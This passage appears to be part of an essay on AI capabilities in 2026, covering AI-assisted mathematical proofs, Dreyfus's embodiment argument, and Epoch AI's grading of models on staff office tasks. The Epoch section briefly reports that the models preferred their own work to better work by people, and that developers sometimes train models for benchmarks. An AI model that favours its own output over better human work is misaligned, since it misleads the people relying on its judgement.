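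This was one of many such results. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem in September. That problem concerns the equations of fluid flow and is also on the Clay Institute's list of million-dollar problems. Expert forecasters then gave only a 10% chance that another problem on the list would be solved by the end of the year. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Yates (2026) wrote that AI had overtaken people in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". Meanwhile, Figure's household robot failed most of its attempts to tidy a living room.

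These proofs change very little for anyone who defines human-level intelligence to include movement. Machines still fall short of that definition, mainly because of their hands. But the robots' failures are irrelevant under Mollick's definition, and he considers Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI.

The proofs count more heavily against the view that thought depends on a body. Claude has never handled an object, but it helped to settle a question that mathematicians had failed to answer for 167 years. Dreyfus's followers reasonably reply that mathematics has exact rules, while his argument was mainly about situations where nobody can say in advance what is relevant. Ordinary conversation is therefore a better test of his view than any theorem, and language models do well at that too, but they depend on what people with bodies have written. A thinking machine probably needs access to what embodied people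 know, but not a body of its own.

The separation fits most easily with the view that intelligence consists of many abilities. A machine can be far ahead of people in one and far behind in another, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel predicted. But the abilities are not completely independent, because some general models that are good at mathematics are also getting better at controlling robots.

Mathematics also provides a more direct test of whether reasoning needs more than speed. If a program searches for a proof by trying every possibility, with only ten options for each line, a machine a billion times faster can search only nine lines further in the same time, because each extra line multiplies the work by ten. The Riemann proof has 17 million lines. Newell, Shaw and Simon's 1956 program could not have found it on any computer that anyone could build. Claude's success depended on training,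 which took a great deal of compute but also produced a better way to search. So reasoning, like vision, needed more than speed, and this conclusion does not assume that reasoning resembles vision or depends on it.

### Office work

AI is also uneven within work that requires no body. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, gives models tasks from its own staff's work and grades the results by the standard it expects of employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in the October round it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, according to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*.

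OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page reports that the same model scores 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Hong and colleagues explain that benchmarks often consist of easily graded tasks and that developers sometimes train models for these benchmarks. Research articles also lack the quick, accurate feedback that Narayanan thought machines need.

The November round included newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The two are about level on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, so a single score can miss differences in how well models do practical work. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first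 attempts and had difficulty picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

Dreyfus predicted that machines without bodies would have much the same trouble picking out what is important. But Claude's average rose from 65% for Fable 5.1 in October to 82% for Fable 5.2 in November. Even if part of that increase came from differences between the two rounds, the newer model had no more of a body than the older one, so better training is a more likely explanation for the rest.
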